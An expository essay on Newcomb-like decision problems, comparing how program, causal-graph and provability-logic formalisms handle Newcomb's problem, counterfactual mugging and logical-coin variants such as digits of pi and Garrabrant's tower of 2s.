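# Newcomb-like cases that program, graph and modal formalisms fail to capture

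## The standard problems and three ways of writing them down

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is uncertain what its choices will bring about. The standard method is to work out the expected utility of each available action (the sum of the values of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability) and take the action with the highest expected utility. This leaves open how to find those probabilities for actions that the agent will not in fact take. The sensible ways of finding them lead to the same choice in most everyday cases, but to different choices in Newcomb-like problems, in which a forecaster, called the predictor or Omega, has predicted the agent's choice and set the payoffs accordingly.

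Philosophers have argued over Newcomb-like problems since 1969. From about 2009 a smaller group, much of it gathered around the web forum LessWrong, began trying to write these problems down so exactly that a program could in principle compute the answer. They have used programs that call the agent, causal graphs with a node for the agent's computation, and sentences of a logic of provability. All three notations handle the textbook cases well, but they have difficulty when the coin toss in a problem is a fact of arithmetic, when the agent has enough computing power to work out what its predictor predicted, or when several such agents have to coordinate.

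### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick introduced Newcomb's problem to philosophers. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017), an agent stands before a transparent box that contains $1,000 and an opaque box that contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only the opaque one ("one-boxing"). A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already left, having put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if and only if she predicted that the agent would one-box.

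Under evidential decision theory, the agent takes the action that would be the best news. She conditions on each action as she would on any other evidence. If she takes one box, the predictor very probably foresaw it, so the expected sum is 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. If she takes both, she gets the sure $1,000 and a 1% chance of the million, for an expected $11,000. So she one-boxes, and with these stakes she would do the same for any predictor accuracy above 50.05%.

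Causal decision theory evaluates an action only by what it causes. The agent's choice can't change whether the opaque box is full. Let p be the probability that it is. One-boxing is then worth p × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is. So she two-boxes, and she typically leaves with $1,000 because the predictor foresaw this and left the opaque box empty.

The smoking lesion problem is a difficulty for evidential theory. It imagines a world where smoking is harmless but a hidden lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. In its simple form, evidential theory tells the agent not to smoke because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion, so she gives up a pleasure for nothing. Causal decision theory gets this case right, and its defenders say that one-boxing is the same mistake and that Newcomb's predictor happens to reward irrational people. In *On Functional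 Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz defends this view for a variant in which both boxes are transparent. He argues that two-boxing is rational there because it guarantees $1,000 more, even though nearly all the one-boxers end up rich. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor responds to the act she forecasts, not to the reasoning behind it, so anyone can get the million by being predictably a one-boxer. This shows that the predictor does not penalize a particular method of deciding, but it does not establish that winnings are the measure of rationality, which is the premise Schwarz rejects.

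Their own proposal, functional decision theory, has the agent ask which output of her decision procedure would lead to the best result. Two working calculators must both display 7336 when someone enters 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other. Similarly, they hold, if the predictor's model of the agent is good, it must give the same output as she does, so an agent who imagines two-boxing should also imagine an empty box. She can therefore one-box in Newcomb's problem. Her choice has no such connection to a lesion, so she can smoke in the smoking lesion problem.

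### Counterfactual mugging and the updateless agent

A second problem separates the evidential theory from functional decision theory and its relatives. In *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov 2009), Omega, whom the agent knows to be honest, tells her that it tossed a fair coin, which fell tails, and asks her for $100. Had the coin fallen heads, Omega would have given her $10,000, but only if it predicted that she would pay on tails. Nothing else depends on her answer, and the two will never meet again.

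Before the toss, the value of being someone who pays is

0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950,

and the value of being someone who refuses is zero. After the toss the first figure looks irrelevant. The coin lies there tails up and the $10,000 is gone. A causal decision theorist keeps her money. So does an evidential one, because once she has conditioned on tails, the news that she pays is news of a $100 loss and of nothing else. Both would have signed up gladly the day before. Nesov notes that, given warning, she could make a contract with a third party to forfeit $1,000 if she ever refused Omega, and so tie her own hands. But she first hears of the game when the coin has already landed.

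An updateless agent pays. It chooses the policy that is best by the prior, where a policy is a rule for what to do after each possible observation. By the prior, "pay if asked" is worth $4,950 and "refuse if asked" is worth nothing. After seeing tails, the agent follows the policy it chose instead of choosing again. *Another attempt to explain UDT* points out that, by assumption, the decision affects both the heads world and the tails world, and the two have equal weight.

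Readers of Nesov's post quickly objected that there could also be a "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to exactly those people who would have refused Omega. They asked why an agent should prepare for one and not the other. The updateless answer is to include both in the prior and calculate each policy's expected value. If the agent meets No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise, paying Omega is the better policy as long as $4,950 × (1 − p) exceeds $10,000 × p, which holds while p is below about one third. The objection doesn't refute the updateless method, but it shows how much the method's recommendation depends on the prior.

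The best-known theory of this kind is updateless decision theory (UDT), which Dai (2009) described in *Towards a New Decision Theory* as a design for an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm S receives an input X, which holds all its memories and sense data, and must return an output Y. For each candidate Y, it works out what would follow, in every world it cares about, from S returning Y on input X. It weights the worlds by the prior and returns the Y with the highest expected utility. It never excludes a world because X rules that world out. A world in which nothing depends on what S does with X adds the same amount to every option's expected utility.

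That is UDT 1.0, and it has a flaw that Dai found soon afterwards. Omega copies an agent, gives the copies the numbers 1 and 2, and pays each of them $10 if, without talking, one picks the letter A and the other B. A copy that considers only the best output for its own number has no reason to prefer either letter. Its twin, reasoning identically, may well settle on the same one, and then both get nothing. UDT 1.1 chooses a whole policy at once, such as "A on 1, B on 2", and each copy then looks up its own line. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes this as a formula. For every mapping f from inputs to outputs, compute

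EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E),

where the sum runs over the ways E in which the worlds might unfold, M(f, E) is the probability of E if the agent implements f, and U(E) is its utility. Call the best mapping f\*. On input X, return f\*(X). (A later version, UDT 2, also decides how long to think before it fixes the policy.)

The formula leaves M largely unspecified. Dai assumed a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that supplies these probabilities, and acknowledged that how to build one was an unsolved problem. The three notations can be read as attempts to specify M further.

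### Programs that call the agent

In *What a reduction of "could" could look like*, Slepnev (2010) represents a decision problem as a world program, which contains the whole situation, calls the agent as a subroutine, and returns the payoff. If 1 stands for one-boxing and 2 for two-boxing, Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor takes three lines of code.

```
def world():
    opaque = 1000000 if agent() == 1 else 0
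    extra = 1000 if agent() == 2 else 0
    return opaque + extra
```

The first call to agent() is the prediction and the second is the act. Since both calls run the same code, they cannot differ.

The agent has the source code of the world and of itself. It cannot run world() to see what happens, because world() would call agent(), which would run world() again, and so on forever. Instead, it reasons about the code. In Slepnev's version, it searches through formal proofs, up to some maximum length, for theorems of the form "if agent() returns A, then world() returns U", then returns the A from the theorem with the largest U. Here it can easily prove, without analyzing the agent's own code, that returning 1 implies $1,000,000 and returning 2 implies $1,000, so it returns 1.

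The agent is deterministic and always returns 1, so the theorem about returning 2 has a false supposition. Since anything follows from a false statement, it might seem that the agent could also prove that two-boxing yields a billion dollars. Slepnev's answer is that if the agent found such a proof, it would two-box, and world() would then have to return a billion, which it doesn't. So no such proof exists, as long as the agent's formal system doesn't prove falsehoods. This argument doesn't rule out spurious proofs that an action has an absurdly bad outcome, because an agent that believes such a proof never takes the action and so never tests it.

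A search with a length limit also depends on an arbitrary number in the code. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (Slepnev 2011) removes the limit by giving the agent an imaginary device that reports whether a given statement has a proof of any length. Slepnev adds a rule, credited to Vladimir Nesov, which the agent applies first: if the formal system proves that the agent does not take some action, the agent takes that action at once. He calls this playing chicken with the universe. The rule lets him prove that the agent one-boxes. Suppose the system proved both that one-boxing yields a million dollars, which is correct, and that it yields $42. One-boxing cannot yield both sums, so the system would also prove that the agent does not one-box. The rule would then make the agent one-box, and the system would have proved a falsehood. If the system proves only truths, each action therefore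 has exactly one provable payoff, the correct one, and the agent takes the million.

The same idea extends to policies. The algorithm in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, tries each policy against each outcome, and returns the first policy that provably leads to the outcome under consideration. In Newcomb's problem, it first tries $1,001,000, which neither policy provably attains. It then tries $1,000,000, finds a proof that one-boxing attains it, and returns one-boxing. The agent doesn't need to be told where it is located in the world. If the predictor runs a copy of the agent written in another programming language, the search will find a proof that the two programs give the same output.

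That convenience has a price. The method works only where proofs of definite outcomes exist, which excludes worlds with real chance in them. Dai's own treatment of counterfactual mugging therefore uses one world program with the coin as its input, and computes

0.5 × (payoff when the coin falls tails) + 0.5 × (payoff when it falls heads).

The tails run deducts $100 if the agent pays when asked. The heads run adds $10,000 if the predictor examines the agent and concludes that it would pay when asked. This assignment of heads and tails is Nesov's, and Dai reverses it. Dai sets the two halves by hand, outside the program.

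### Graphs with a node for the computation

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences. In Judea Pearl's calculus for these graphs, intervening on a variable means cutting the arrows that lead into it, setting it to a chosen value, and letting the change propagate along the arrows that lead out. A natural way to express causal decision theory in these terms is to intervene on the node for the agent's act.

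MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, give each ordinary variable a second node for the mechanism that produces it. Alongside the decision D there is then a node D̃, the agent's decision rule. In Newcomb's problem the predictor's way of predicting depends on D̃, the prediction P depends on that, and the payoff U depends on P and on D. Three decision theories become three one-line instructions about the same picture. Each says to maximise one of these quantities, where Obs stands for what the agent has observed and "do" marks an intervention:

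- evidential: E[U | D = d, Obs]
- causal: E[U | do(D = d), Obs]
- functional: E[U | do(D̃ = d̃)]

An evidential agent treats her act as evidence about her decision rule, and therefore about the prediction, so she one-boxes. A causal agent sets D directly, which cuts the arrow from D̃ to D. Her act then carries no information about the prediction, so she two-boxes. A functional agent sets the decision rule itself, which affects U through both her act and the prediction, so she one-boxes. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) describes the same intervention with one added node, FDT(x), for the output of the agent's decision function on the problem x.

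The third formula omits Obs, which makes the theory updateless. Counterfactual mugging can be drawn as a graph of this kind, with the coin as an extra node. If we intervene on the decision rule, the expected value of paying is $4,950 when the coin is left open, but −$100 when we first condition on tails. MacDermott and colleagues make the same point with transparent boxes. An evidential agent who sees the contents two-boxes, because her act no longer gives her any evidence about them, while a functional agent chooses her rule without conditioning on what she sees, and one-boxes.

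The difficulty is deciding which arrows to draw. MacDermott and colleagues consider the prisoner's dilemma against a twin that runs the same source code. Intervening on the agent's policy might mean changing the physical result of compiling the code on one machine, which leaves the twin unaffected, or changing how the code compiles everywhere, which changes the twin too. Pearl's theory covers the first kind of intervention. Functional decision theory needs the second, and nobody has a procedure for deriving a graph for that kind from a description of the world. Soares and Fallenstein ask how a reasoner can recognise its own algorithm when the other copy is in a foreign programming language, or how it should connect itself to an opponent who does the same thing 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* calls the lack of any method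 for finding such dependencies in raw data the theory's biggest open problem. On the conventional side of the field, Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, still finds no unified modelling language in decision theory and offers as a candidate structural equations, in which each variable is a function of its causes and of random disturbances.

### Sentences with a provability operator

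The third notation requires some background in logic. Peano arithmetic (PA) is a standard set of axioms for the natural numbers with addition and multiplication, including the principle of induction. Statements about programs and proofs can be coded as statements about numbers, so PA can express claims such as "this program returns 1" or "PA proves this sentence". ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, is a foundation for nearly all of mathematics. It proves everything that PA proves about numbers and some things PA cannot, including that PA is free of contradiction. A reasoner who uses ZFC can therefore settle questions about a PA reasoner that the PA reasoner cannot settle about itself.

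A theory is sound if everything it proves is true. Soundness is stronger than consistency, which requires only that the theory never prove a contradiction. Slepnev's argument that his agent one-boxes requires PA to be sound, because consistency alone would not rule out PA proving a false sentence about the agent.

By Löb's theorem (1953), for any sentence φ, if PA proves "if PA proves φ, then φ is true", then PA proves φ. The quoted statement means only that a PA proof of φ would be reliable, yet PA can prove it only for those φ that it proves anyway. Taking φ to be "0 = 1" gives Gödel's result that a consistent PA cannot prove its own consistency. The theorem also lets us prove φ in PA by showing in PA that a proof of φ would make φ true. Many sentences about agents that act on proofs about themselves can be proved this way, and *Embedded Agency (2019)*, a survey of the problems facing agents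 that are part of the world they reason about, uses the theorem to show how such an agent can argue itself into a bad choice.

Provability logic, studied since the early 1970s according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, expresses this in a small language with the ordinary connectives ("and", "not", "if") and one extra operator, □, where □φ means "PA proves φ". According to *A primer on provability logic*, the system GL proves a formula exactly when PA proves every arithmetical sentence of that form. GL is useful for decision problems for two reasons. First, sentences may refer to themselves, as in "p holds if and only if PA does not prove p", and such a definition has exactly one solution, up to provable equivalence, as long as the self-reference stays inside a □. Second, a program can always determine whether GL proves a given formula, though long formulas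 may take a very long time. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) introduced "modal agents" in this language to model programs that read each other's source code before they play.

A modal decision problem is then a set of sentences, one for each action and one for each outcome, with formulas that connect them. Write *one* and *two* for the agent's two actions in Newcomb's problem, *million* and *thousand* for the outcomes. The world consists of two formulas:

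*million* ↔ *one*  and  *thousand* ↔ *two*.

The agent follows the updateless rule described earlier. It checks the sentences □(*one* → *million*), □(*two* → *million*), and so on down to the worse outcome, and takes the action named in the first one that holds. The world's definition may use the agent's sentences directly, just as world() calls agent(), but the agent's definition may mention the world only inside a □. This restriction prevents the endless regress and guarantees that the definitions have a solution.

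Since *million* is by definition equivalent to *one*, the first sentence on the list is true if PA proves "if *one*, then *one*". PA does prove this, so the agent one-boxes. The order of the list does not matter here. If □(*two* → *million*) came first, it would be true only if PA proved that the agent does not two-box. Such a proof would make the agent two-box, so its conclusion would be false, and a sound theory proves nothing false.

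### What the encodings take as given

The agent gets the million in Newcomb's problem under all three notations, and the updateless agent pays in counterfactual mugging when the coin is ordinary. In each case, the person who writes the problem down has settled some questions beforehand.

One is the weight of each possible world. For a fair coin, ½ and ½ is a natural choice, so Dai can type the numbers in and the graph can include them at the coin's node. The modal sentences have no place for them. Suppose instead that Omega uses a logical coin, such as the parity of a distant digit of pi. One of the two "worlds" then contradicts arithmetic, and it is unclear why it should get any weight. Slepnev, posting as cousin_it (2014), ran into this problem in *Single player extensive-form games as a model of UDT* with a fourth notation, the game trees of economics. The trees gave the right answer to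 counterfactual mugging with an ordinary coin but lacked the detail for the logical version. When a reader drew a tree for that version anyway, with ½ on each branch, Slepnev replied that the drawing did not explain the crucial thing, the prior over logical facts.

The program and graph formalisms also fix in advance what "if I did otherwise" means. For the program agent, it means whatever can be proved from that supposition, and in the graph it means whatever lies downstream of the computation node. Conditional probability can't supply the meaning instead. *Embedded Agency* points out that an agent who knows what it will do gives every other action probability zero, so conditioning on one of those actions means dividing by zero. In Newcomb's problem, the easy proofs happen to be the sensible ones, and it is obvious where the graph's arrows go.

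The three formalisms also leave out how the agent's reasoning power compares with the predictor's. In the program, the prediction is a call to agent(), which returns the right answer however long the agent thinks. In the graph, an arrow from the decision rule to the prediction specifies that the predictor responds to the agent. The symbol □ covers proofs of every length, so it cannot express that one party has time for a proof and the other doesn't. Slepnev found that his trees could not represent an agent that can simulate its predictor, because that case is about uncertainty over the results of computation.

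Finally, only one agent in these encodings has a choice to make. The predictor has no goals and only computes, and even Dai's two numbered copies share their code and goals, which is why they arrive at the same policy. Slepnev warned in his first post that an agent who uses the same proof search to reason about a different agent "will fail miserably".

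## Counterfactual mugging when the coin is a fact of arithmetic

Nesov also posed counterfactual mugging without a coin. Omega tells the agent that it has just worked out the 10,000th decimal digit of pi. The digit is 8, which is even, so Omega asks for $100. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, provided the agent would have paid on an even digit. The agent did not know the digit before Omega spoke. If it therefore puts a weight of ½ on each parity, paying has an expected value of $4,950, by the same calculation as for the coin.

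A coin that fell tails could have fallen heads, but the 10,000th digit of pi could not have been odd. Nesov offered the example to attack this distinction. An agent that has not yet done the calculation has to plan for both results, and in Nesov's view this is all that "could" means in decision-making. Anyone who writes down the problem must still specify what happens if the digit is odd and how much weight to give that case.

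### The missing branch

The result of an ordinary coin flip is an input to the world program, so a theorist can run the program once for heads and once for tails and give each run half the weight.

With a digit of pi there is only one run, because the program itself calculates the parity.

```
def world(n):
    if digit_of_pi(n) % 2 == 0:
        return -100 if agent(n) == "pay" else 0
    else:
        return 10000 if agent(n) == "pay" else 0
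```

Here agent(n) is the agent's answer when Omega tells it that the nth digit is even. For n = 10,000 the last line never runs. An agent that searches for proofs, as Slepnev's does, can prove that the digit is even, that paying returns −$100 and that refusing returns $0, so it refuses. If its search is too short to determine whether the digit is even, it can still prove that refusing returns $0, since both lines return $0 when it refuses. It can't prove any definite payoff for paying, so it also refuses in this case.

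Adding "the 10,000th digit of pi is odd" to the axioms does not restore the odd branch, because PA proves the digit is even. The enlarged system is inconsistent, so it proves that paying yields $10,000, that it yields −$100, and every other statement. The modal sentences have the same problem, because PA settles the parity of any particular digit. Assigning probability ½ to a node of a causal graph leaves the prior unexplained, as it did in the game trees.

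Shortly after Nesov's first post, *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* asked where the two 0.5s come from, even when the coin is ordinary. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* contains part of an answer. In the story, Omega announces that the coin has landed tails. The theorist extrapolates a 50–50 prior from the story and gives it to the updateless agent. This step is so familiar with coins that hardly anyone notices it. When a digit replaces the coin, the agent has to set aside something it knows or could find out, and it is unclear how much else it must then set aside.

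### Garrabrant's tower of 2s

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant built an example in which the weight decides the answer. A deterministic agent knows a good deal of mathematics, including the fact that a tower of five 2s,

2^(2^(2^(2^2))) = 2^65,536,

begins with the digit 2. Omega comes up to the agent and shows it Omega's own source code. The code first calculates the leading digit of the tower. If that digit is even, Omega shows the agent the code and asks for $10. If it is odd, Omega tries to predict what the agent would do if the digit were even, and pays the agent $9 if and only if it predicts that the agent would have paid.

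To decide, the agent has to work through a series of suppositions, most of them false.

1. The agent pays. The tower still begins with a 2, so the agent loses $10.
2. The agent refuses and loses nothing. Either this or the previous supposition describes what really happens.
3. The tower begins with an odd digit. The agent can't rely on Omega's code to tell it about this world, because for all it knows Omega would not exist there. It has to work out for itself what such a world contains. If the game does not take place there, the agent should probably keep its money. Suppose it finds Omega running the same code.
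4. Inside the odd world, Omega supposes that the tower begins with an even digit and asks what the agent would then do. If Omega's supposition exactly undoes the agent's, Omega ends up looking at the real world.
5. In the odd world, the agent is of the paying kind and receives $9.
6. In the odd world, the agent is of the refusing kind and receives nothing.
7. The agent does not know how the tower begins. What probability would it then give to an even digit?

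An agent could complete the first six steps without error and still not know what to do. The missing weight can't come from either world, because the digit is certain to be even in one and odd in the other.

For the seventh step Garrabrant uses Benford's law. In collections of numbers that spread over many orders of magnitude, the share that begins with the digit d is close to log₁₀(1 + 1/d), and the powers of 2 obey this exactly in the long run. The probability of an even leading digit is then

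log₁₀(3/2) + log₁₀(5/4) + log₁₀(7/6) + log₁₀(9/8) ≈ 0.1761 + 0.0969 + 0.0669 + 0.0512 = 0.3911,

or 39.11%. That leaves 60.89% for an odd one. The expected gain from paying is

0.6089 × $9 − 0.3911 × $10 ≈ $1.57,

so the agent should pay.

At these stakes, paying is worthwhile only if the probability of an even digit is below 9/19, or about 47.4%. An agent that treated the parity as a fair coin would expect to lose 50 cents by paying and would refuse. An agent that treated the nine possible leading digits as equally likely would put the probability of an even one at 4/9, expect to gain 56 cents, and pay. With Nesov's stakes of $10,000 against $100, the agent should pay unless the probability of an even digit exceeds 99%, so almost any prior that reflects uncertainty about the digit leads to the same choice.

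Benford's law is sensible to use if one has forgotten the tower's first digit, but Garrabrant offers no rule for what to forget. The agent could recover the digit by multiplying 65,536 by log₁₀ 2, which is about 0.30103. The product is about 19,728.302, and a fractional part of .302 means that the number begins with a 2. So the agent in the seventh step must put aside the digit and not do that multiplication, but still remember Benford's law.

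### Winning both ways

Some readers saw no reason for the agent to ignore its own calculation of the digit. Suppose it can't calculate the digit today but will be able to when Omega calls. Today, it can give its later self a rule, which is to calculate the digit and agree to pay only if it is odd. If the digit is even, Omega asks for $100 and the agent refuses. If the digit is odd, Omega simulates the later self, which finds the digit odd and agrees to pay, so Omega hands over $10,000. An agent that updates on its own calculation therefore gets $10,000 when the digit is odd and loses nothing when it is even, while an agent that ignores the calculation loses $100 whenever the digit is even.

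This is correct for the program above. A proof-searching agent with enough time returns "refuse" for n = 10,000. The 10,001st digit is 5, so for n = 10,001 it returns "pay" and collects $10,000. No other agent does better on both digits.

Nesov answers that this Omega has asked the wrong question. When the digit is 5, Omega is supposed to find out what the agent would do if it were even. Running the unaltered agent can't reveal that, because the simulated agent will also find a 5. Nesov's Omega therefore edits the agent's code. Where the code says "if the 10,001st digit is odd, pay", Omega replaces the condition, which is true, with "false" and runs the altered program. The altered program does not pay, so Omega keeps the $10,000. Against this Omega, the calculating agent gets nothing whether the digit is even or odd, while an agent that simply pays when asked has an expected gain of $4,950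 under a 50–50 prior.

So the two sides disagree about what Omega computes, and each is right about its own version of Omega. Nesov's version is closer to the original problem, in which the reward depends on what the agent would do in the losing case. But it is hard to specify everything Omega must alter. A wary agent could calculate the digit by two different methods. If the results disagreed, it would conclude that it was inside Omega's test and agree to pay; if they agreed, it would trust the digit and refuse. An Omega that altered only one of the calculations would then reward an agent that never pays in reality. To prevent this, Omega must also alter the second calculation and any theorem the agent might use as a check.

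A reader asked Nesov whether the agent should also pay if Omega's question were about the parity of 0. Nesov thought the idea still applied in principle, but that replacing the agent's knowledge would be much harder. An agent's knowledge of a distant digit of pi comes from one procedure, which Omega can find and replace, but the fact that 1 is odd affects far more of the agent's thinking. Theories of impossible suppositions are meant to specify what should change along with such a fact, while Nesov's sketch relies on an intuitive grasp of where the knowledge is located.

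Dai suggested a way to reach Nesov's conclusion without treating false arithmetic as possible. If Omega tests altered copies, an agent whose calculation comes out "even" can't tell whether the digit is even or the agent is an altered copy in a world where the digit is odd. The agent therefore learns nothing from its calculation and should act as if it had never done the calculation. This argument needs only ordinary uncertainty about one's own source code. However, the agent must still assign some probability to the digit being even, and by hypothesis it can't get that probability from its calculation.

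### Whether there is a problem to solve

A more radical objection is that the problem has no answer because its central question is meaningless. Suppose that Omega pays on an odd digit if and only if the agent would have paid had the digit been even and had the agent verified this. If the digit is odd, verification would have shown that it is odd. The agent cannot correctly verify a falsehood, so there is no fact about what it would have done after doing so. One could ask instead what the agent would do if its verification malfunctioned, but that question is about a faulty agent.

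The difficulty disappears if the agent doesn't verify the digit. Omega can tell the agent, truly or falsely, that the digit is even and see what it does, because a program gives a definite response to an input whether or not the input is true. The same move helps with an older puzzle, Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a driver rescues a stranded traveller only if she predicts that he will pay her once they reach town. A perfect predictor never rescues a traveller who would not pay, so it is odd to ask what such a traveller does in town. But the driver can consider how he would respond to the experience of being in town, which has a definite answer even if he never gets there.

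This reply makes Omega's prediction well defined, but an agent that hears "the digit is even" and then checks for itself is back in the program above, where it can win both ways. For an agent that can't check, the digit works much like an ordinary coin. In the disputed case, the agent checks, and Omega asks what it would have done if the check had come out the other way. Critics argue that this question has no objective answer and that Omega's answer depends on the details of its code. If an agent knew that code and the reward were large enough, it would rewrite itself into whatever form led Omega to the profitable answer. The critics conclude that no decision algorithm that has to face such problems could be reflectively consistent, meaning that an agent using it would never choose to replace it. That seems right as long as Omega's method is left open. The objection doesn't apply to a version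 that states the method in full, but then the right choice may depend on the method.

### A card game and a double mugging

Garrabrant also devised a card game with the structure of counterfactual mugging in which no predictor has to suppose anything impossible. Alice receives a card that is High or Low with equal chance, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states a probability p that the card is High. Alice loses p² dollars whatever the card is. Bob loses p² dollars if it is Low and (1 − p)² dollars if it is High, so he has an incentive to state his true belief. Bob can't see Alice's face, but he is very good at working out how she thinks.

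Alice looks at her card and sees that it is Low. If she shows it, Bob says 0 and she loses nothing. But if she always shows Low cards, Bob will know that any hidden card is High, so she would lose a full dollar with a High card. Her average loss under that rule is 50 cents. If she never shows a card, Bob always says ½ and she always loses 25 cents. Showing Low cards only some of the time gives an average between the two. Alice therefore does best on average by never showing her card, even though this means giving up 25 cents when she holds a Low card for the sake of a situation she knows she isn't in.

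The card becomes a logical coin if a pseudorandom generator deals it. The generator's output is a fact of arithmetic, but neither player can predict it, and the game remains well defined. Bob doesn't know the card, so he doesn't have to suppose that a known card is different. He reasons about Alice's rule as poker players do. So the structure of counterfactual mugging does not depend on an incoherent question. Nesov's case is harder because Omega does know the digit. In a single game, Alice has a reason to hide a Low card only if she believes that Bob can work out her rule, though an agent that meets Omega has to make the same kind of assumption.

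Chris Leong and Slepnev independently proposed another variant, the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma. Omega tosses a coin and asks the agent for $100 however the coin lands. Omega then pays the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid had the coin landed the other way. An agent that pays in both cases ends up with $9,900 either way, while one that refuses in both cases ends up with nothing. Leong also describes a version with a digit of pi, in which Omega predicts how the agent would respond to an input that reports the opposite parity. How the agent would respond to an input is well defined even when the input is false, so the payoffs are again $9,900 and nothing.

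This comparison does not depend on a prior over digits. If p is the probability of an even digit, the agent that always pays expects p × $9,900 + (1 − p) × $9,900, which is $9,900 for every p. *Two Types of Updatelessness* calls such cases "all-upside" because being updateless leaves the agent better off in the situation it is actually in. Counterfactual mugging is "mixed-upside" because the gain goes to another possible self, one that the agent no longer believes in when it decides. Whether paying has the higher expected value in that case depends entirely on the prior.

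Leong took the double mugging as evidence that an agent should look beyond the branch it is in. But an agent that knows it would make the same choice in both branches can reason as in Newcomb's problem, without caring what happens in the other branch. If it pays now, Omega has predicted that it would pay in the other branch too, so it will receive $10,000 in this one. An evidential agent who believes that her two choices are strongly correlated can also collect $9,900 this way. Leong conceded the point and suggested raising the price on tails to $200. Willingness to pay $100 would then no longer imply willingness to pay $200, so the agent would have to compare whole policies. This may repair the argument for thinking in policies, but an agent that pays in both branches still gains money in each. In Nesov's problem, an agent that faces an even digit gets nothing back, so the double mugging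 gives it no reason to pay.

### When the agent can calculate, and who chose the number

The argument for paying depends on choosing a policy while the digit is unknown, so it fails if the agent or its designer can work out the digit first. A designer who knew the digit was even would build the agent to refuse. If nobody on the agent's side can ever work out the digit, the argument is as strong as it was for the coin. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* describes the hard case, in which the agent will be able to calculate the digit after it receives the offer, but someone has to fix its decision algorithm earlier, while the digit is still uncertain.

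The argument for paying in that case begins with the designer, whose only relevant decision about the later agent is whether it pays when asked. Building an agent that pays amounts to accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. A designer who gives each parity a probability of ½ should accept, and so should build an agent that pays even when it has a proof that the digit is even. Nesov objected that the designer has more than a yes-or-no choice, since the agent's program can refer to a digit that the designer does not know. But Omega asks for money only when the digit is even, so an agent that refuses whenever it calculates an even digit will always refuse when asked. If Omega alters the calculation when it makes its prediction, this rule is worth no more than always refusing.

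*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, which records discussions at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contrasts a "stupid" agent that can't calculate the digit and should pay with a "smart" agent that finds the digit as obvious as 1 = 1 and should refuse. Yet if the stupid agent had to write a smart one, it would write one that pays. That smart agent still shouldn't ignore arithmetic in general, because if someone offers it a plain bet on the same digit, it should calculate the digit and bet accordingly. It therefore has to treat the digit as open in the mugging and as settled in the bet. Policy selection and constructions of logical priors are both attempts to make an agent do that.

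In Dai's original problem of this kind, a machine that wants only paperclips learns that Omega has calculated the millionth digit of pi, found it odd, and therefore given the machine control of a universe that can yield either 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples. Had the digit been even, a machine that wants only staples would have controlled a universe that could yield either 10²⁰ paperclips or 10¹⁰ staples. The staple machine now asks the paperclip machine to hand over control. Before the paperclip machine knew the digit, it would have agreed to swap, since a half chance of 10²⁰ paperclips is far better than a half chance of 10¹⁰. Once the machine in control knows the digit, it gains nothing by swapping, so the larger prize is lost whether the digit is odd or even. Dai was not sure that the staple machine is right, and asked what deal one would have made without knowing that 1 + 1 = 2.

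*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* raises the same doubt by repeating the problem. Omega returns every week and asks for another $100 because of the same digit. If the gains and losses add up, the choice between paying forever and never paying has the same form as the choice in a single week, so the usual updateless agent pays forever. Many people who would pay once will feel foolish by the hundredth week, and more so with a digit than with a coin. That feeling does not refute the calculation, but it suggests that the agent was never meant to use the original probability of ½ forever.

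The weight also depends on how Omega chooses its question. Nesov stipulates that Omega's decision to run the game does not depend on the digit. Without that stipulation, an Omega that knew the digits of pi beforehand could approach the agent only about even ones and collect $100 every time. If Omega tossed an ordinary coin to decide which parity loses, the agent could use ½ even for a digit it already knows, because the toss is random. Choosing at random which digit to ask about would have a similar effect. Even a non-random choice may be enough, if the agent can verify that the reason for it had nothing to do with pi. For example, if Omega rewards the agent when some digit is 0, 2 or 5, and picked those numbers because people have ten fingers, the agent can reasonably behave as though the chance of a reward were 0.3.

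Garrabrant's 39.11% rests on an assumption of this sort. It is right for an Omega that likes towers of exponents, but a different Omega might have picked a digit of pi, which is even with probability ½. If the agent gives probability q to the first kind of Omega and the rest to the second, the probability of an even digit is 0.3911q + 0.5(1 − q), and paying is worthwhile only if q exceeds about 24%. This reasoning replaces uncertainty about arithmetic with uncertainty about Omega's habits, which any ordinary prior can represent. It fails if the number is written into the world program and nobody chose it. The agent must then assign probabilities either to the program's possible origins or to the arithmetic itself.

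## Probabilities for mathematical statements as a prior

The weight on the odd branch has to come from somewhere, and the natural place to look is probability theory. But probability theory sets this weight to zero. One of its rules is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, apply the rule to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If the claim is true, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, in the logician's sense that the first is never true without the second. Anyone who follows the rule must therefore be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the claim is false, the same argument applies to its denial. For Nesov's digit, the value of paying becomes

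1 × (−$100) + 0 × $10,000 = −$100.

Conditioning on an odd digit would again mean dividing by zero.

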